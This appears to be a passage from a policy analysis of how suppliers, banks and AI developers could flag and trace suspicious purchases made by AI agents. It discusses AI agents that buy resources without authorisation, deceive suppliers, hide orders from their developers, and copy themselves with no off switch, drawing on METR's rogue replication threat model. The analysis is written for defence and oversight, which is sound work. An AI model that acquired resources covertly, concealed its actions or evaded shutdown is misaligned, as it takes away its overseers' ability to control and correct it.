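An expert may also hand over the answer gradually. An engineer might solve most of the problem in the first phone call and spend the next week writing it up, so delaying the final report would achieve little. A laboratory test is easier to control, because the buyer learns nothing until the laboratory releases the figures. Physical goods are easier still to control, since the police can sometimes seize them after delivery, as they did with Larry Wayne Harris's plague bacteria.

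A late warning still has some value. Investigators who read the delivered report can find out what the buyer now knows, and may be able to work out what it will need next.

### From an order to the AI behind it

Finding the AI behind a purchase is probably the hardest step. The supplier may have only a company name and an email address. The AI's developer may have the whole conversation in which the AI wrote to the supplier, but not know that the supplier found the order suspicious.

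One approach is to trace the order from the supplier to the account holder, then to the login that placed it, the computer running the agent, and finally the model. If each of these four steps took five days and worked 70% of the time, the full trace would take 20 days and succeed 24% of the time. A reliable know-your-agent credential might replace two of the steps, which would cut the time to ten days and raise the chance of success to 49%.

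Searching for the text would be quicker. The supplier could send the developer a suspicious message, and the developer could search its logs for the same words. This might take minutes if the developer had kept the conversation. The supplier would first have to work out which developer to ask, or contact several. Developers would also need to prevent anyone from using such requests to pry into a competitor's conversations. The search would find nothing if the AI was an open-weight model running on a private machine.

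Tracing a payment to an account can lead to the wrong person. In March 2025, a senior citizen in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account after receiving false instructions for a property purchase. The FBI team froze the account and learned that its owner was also a victim, of an overpayment scam. Someone had told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

Even correctly identifying the organisation behind an AI system might not lead to anyone in control of it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that keep running after an organisation thinks it has shut them down. Their actions would still be attributable to that organisation, even though nobody there was supervising them. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US security officials responding to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and establishing who was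 behind the attack emerged as a key need.

How far an investigator has to trace a purchase depends on who is directing it. If a person is using an AI to buy help for a crime, the police need to find that person, and which model they used may hardly matter. If the AI is acting on its own, it can look for another way to pay after one bank account is closed, so somebody eventually has to find and stop the model.

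### Who may pass a flag on

Each step is easier if the organisations can share what they know. For American banks, the main rule is section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act. FinCEN's *Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* describes it as a safe harbour, meaning registered institutions are not liable for what they share under it.

McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b) information sharing includes fraud* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains what FinCEN's June 2026 fact sheet allows. Banks can share names, monitoring alerts and camera footage in real time and in any format. They can also share information about an attempted transaction, and the bank receiving the information doesn't need a connection with the customer. A bank that refused a suspicious buyer could warn other banks before the buyer opened an account with them. It still can't disclose that it has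 filed a suspicious activity report, unless the banks are preparing a joint one.

Participation is voluntary. The number of registered institutions equals about 2% of the roughly 335,000 businesses that file reports with FinCEN, though some of those businesses may not be eligible. Pape adds that many banks were wary of sharing information about fraud before the clarification, and that a later administration could rewrite the guidance.

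In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority encourages the paying and receiving banks to exchange information about delayed payments. But companies told the regulator that they had no legal framework or shared platform for doing this when a customer submits a payment.

Section 314(b) does not protect a bank that shares a customer's details with an AI developer, because a developer is not a financial institution. The section also covers only suspected terrorism or money laundering, which includes handling the proceeds of crimes such as fraud. A strange laboratory order paid for with legally obtained money might not qualify.

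It is unclear whether any standing channel exists in late 2026 for reporting a suspicious purchase to an AI developer or to a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute. FinCEN Exchange could perhaps become one. It is a voluntary programme in which FinCEN, the police, security agencies, banks and other private companies meet to discuss financial crime, and its rules appear broad enough to include an AI developer. Its topics in the 2025 fiscal year included Iran, drug cartels and technology for fighting scams, but apparently not purchases by AI systems.

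A supplier has more freedom than a bank because it can report an order directly to the police. Under the new US policy on DNA screening, some flagged orders will also go to the FBI automatically. The FBI would then need a developer's help, which it could request, but this extra step would slow the response.

A government institute that received such a flag would need a way to judge how serious it was. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a scale from level 0, for normal operation, to level 5, where people can no longer correct the system and the harm is widespread. It also lists seven signs that people may be losing control of an AI. One is that the AI acquires resources without authorisation, which includes recruiting human help.

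A single unauthorised purchase by a deployed AI would probably count as level 2, an isolated incident. If the AI had also deceived the supplier and hidden the order from its developer, the case might reach level 4, which covers evidence of strategic concealment and cases that combine at least three signs. But the institute could use the scale this way only if it already knew that an AI had made the purchase and what its owner had authorised.

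### A group of AIs with no off switch

All of this assumes that the AI can be stopped. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made the pessimistic case in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), which considers AI agents that copy themselves and operate without human control. METR found no decisive barrier to such agents earning money and obtaining computing power, and judged that it would be impractical for authorities to shut down groups of agents that hid.

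If METR is right, an investigator could do everything correctly and still fail, because other copies of the AI could keep running elsewhere after the bank freezes an account and the cloud provider closes a server. Agents that could already earn money and run their own computers would also not need to buy expertise to survive, so they might never place an order that a specialist would recognise as dangerous.

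Later work by Barnett (2026), who works at the same institute as Rahman, supports this view. *The Closing Window* classes the release of autonomous AI models as almost impossible to reverse. Barnett points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips can run on a few. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and it may be infeasible to prove that every copy of a model is gone. He concludes that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, because controlling them afterwards is much harder.

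*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) agrees that a population of self-copying agents would have no single off switch, but it also describes extra barriers for an AI acting on its own. The AI would have to steal or recreate its own weights, and the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware than smaller ones. These barriers would protect best against the most worrying models, at least until hardware becomes cheaper or models become more efficient.

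Growth may also make a group easier to find. More copies need more computing power, and somebody has to supply it and be paid. Rahman's analysis of hardware suggests that authorities can follow large equipment purchases more easily than fees for advice. A small group would attract less attention but could do less.

METR's argument is therefore stronger against trying to remove every copy of the AI than against the more modest aim of denying the group a particular skill. A laboratory can refuse to run a test without knowing how many copies exist or where they are. If the group can't do the test itself and no other laboratory will accept the order, that refusal limits what the group can do even while it keeps running.

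### What one blocked order can achieve

Refusing a buyer can delay the plan and reveal more of it, even if the buyer then goes to another supplier.

Even a short delay can make a slow investigation worthwhile. In the earlier example of five purchases in a row, a flag on the fourth order on day 20 starts a 20-day response, which finishes on day 40, one day after the effort ends. If the supplier notices something odd and holds that order for five days, the effort ends on day 44 instead, and the investigators can stop it on day 40.

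The benefit depends on the buyer waiting. If the buyer cancels after one day and immediately finds an equally fast supplier, the effort finishes on day 40, and the investigators are again just too late. A second supplier that recognised the order would add further delay.

The Missouri case shows how blocking one payment can help expose another fraud. In April 2025, a month after the freeze, a city government in Oregon lost more than $6 million to a similar fraud. The FBI team searched its records and found that the money was going to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank asked the sending bank to check the payment instructions. They turned out to be fraudulent, and the sending bank recalled the payment.

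This worked because both payments went to one account and the FBI had kept a record of the first. An AI system paying five different specialists would not produce the same match. Investigators would need to examine the payer's details instead, since a shared bank account, delivery address or agent credential might connect the orders.

Blocking an order also alerts the buyer that somebody is suspicious. The police sometimes prefer to let an effort continue while they learn more, as the FBI did with Aldawsari. That is riskier with expertise, because results can't be taken back once the buyer has them. A reasonable compromise is for the supplier to delay the work, giving the buyer an ordinary reason, while investigators look for the other orders. If the next result would complete the project, investigators should stop its delivery, even though they may lose the trail.

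### Honest customers who have to wait

Most customers affected by these measures will have done nothing wrong. If suppliers held each of the 10,000 falsely flagged orders in the earlier example for three days, the delays to honest customers would total 30,000 days. If suppliers held only orders that also failed the second test, the total would fall to about 30 days.

A supplier can often question a customer after the first flag without delaying the order. It can then hold only the orders of customers whose answers make no sense. This would be harder for a bank, which may have only a few hours before it has to send the money.

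A mistaken hold can do much more harm than its length suggests. A small company might miss a grant deadline because its test results arrived three days late. Under the UK rule, the bank would have to reimburse interest and charges that the delay caused directly, but not wider losses such as a missed investment. In *HMT consultation on delaying payments where fraud is suspected*, the British consumer group Which? supported the power to delay payments but warned against impeding legitimate ones.

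Customers may also find it hard to clear their names. The Financial Conduct Authority normally expects a bank to tell the payer about a delay and the reasons for it. But if the bank suspects the payer, it no longer has to share its concerns. An honest company whose purchases look strange might get no explanation.

Cutting off access to an AI model can do the most damage to an innocent customer, because a business may use the same account for customer service, accounting and software. Before closing the account, a developer could remove the agent's ability to make purchases and ask the owner about the suspicious order. If the owner did not know about the order, these steps might be enough to stop the agent. If the owner has the harmful purpose, the question will reveal the investigation, so the developer would have to decide whether it suspected the owner before asking.
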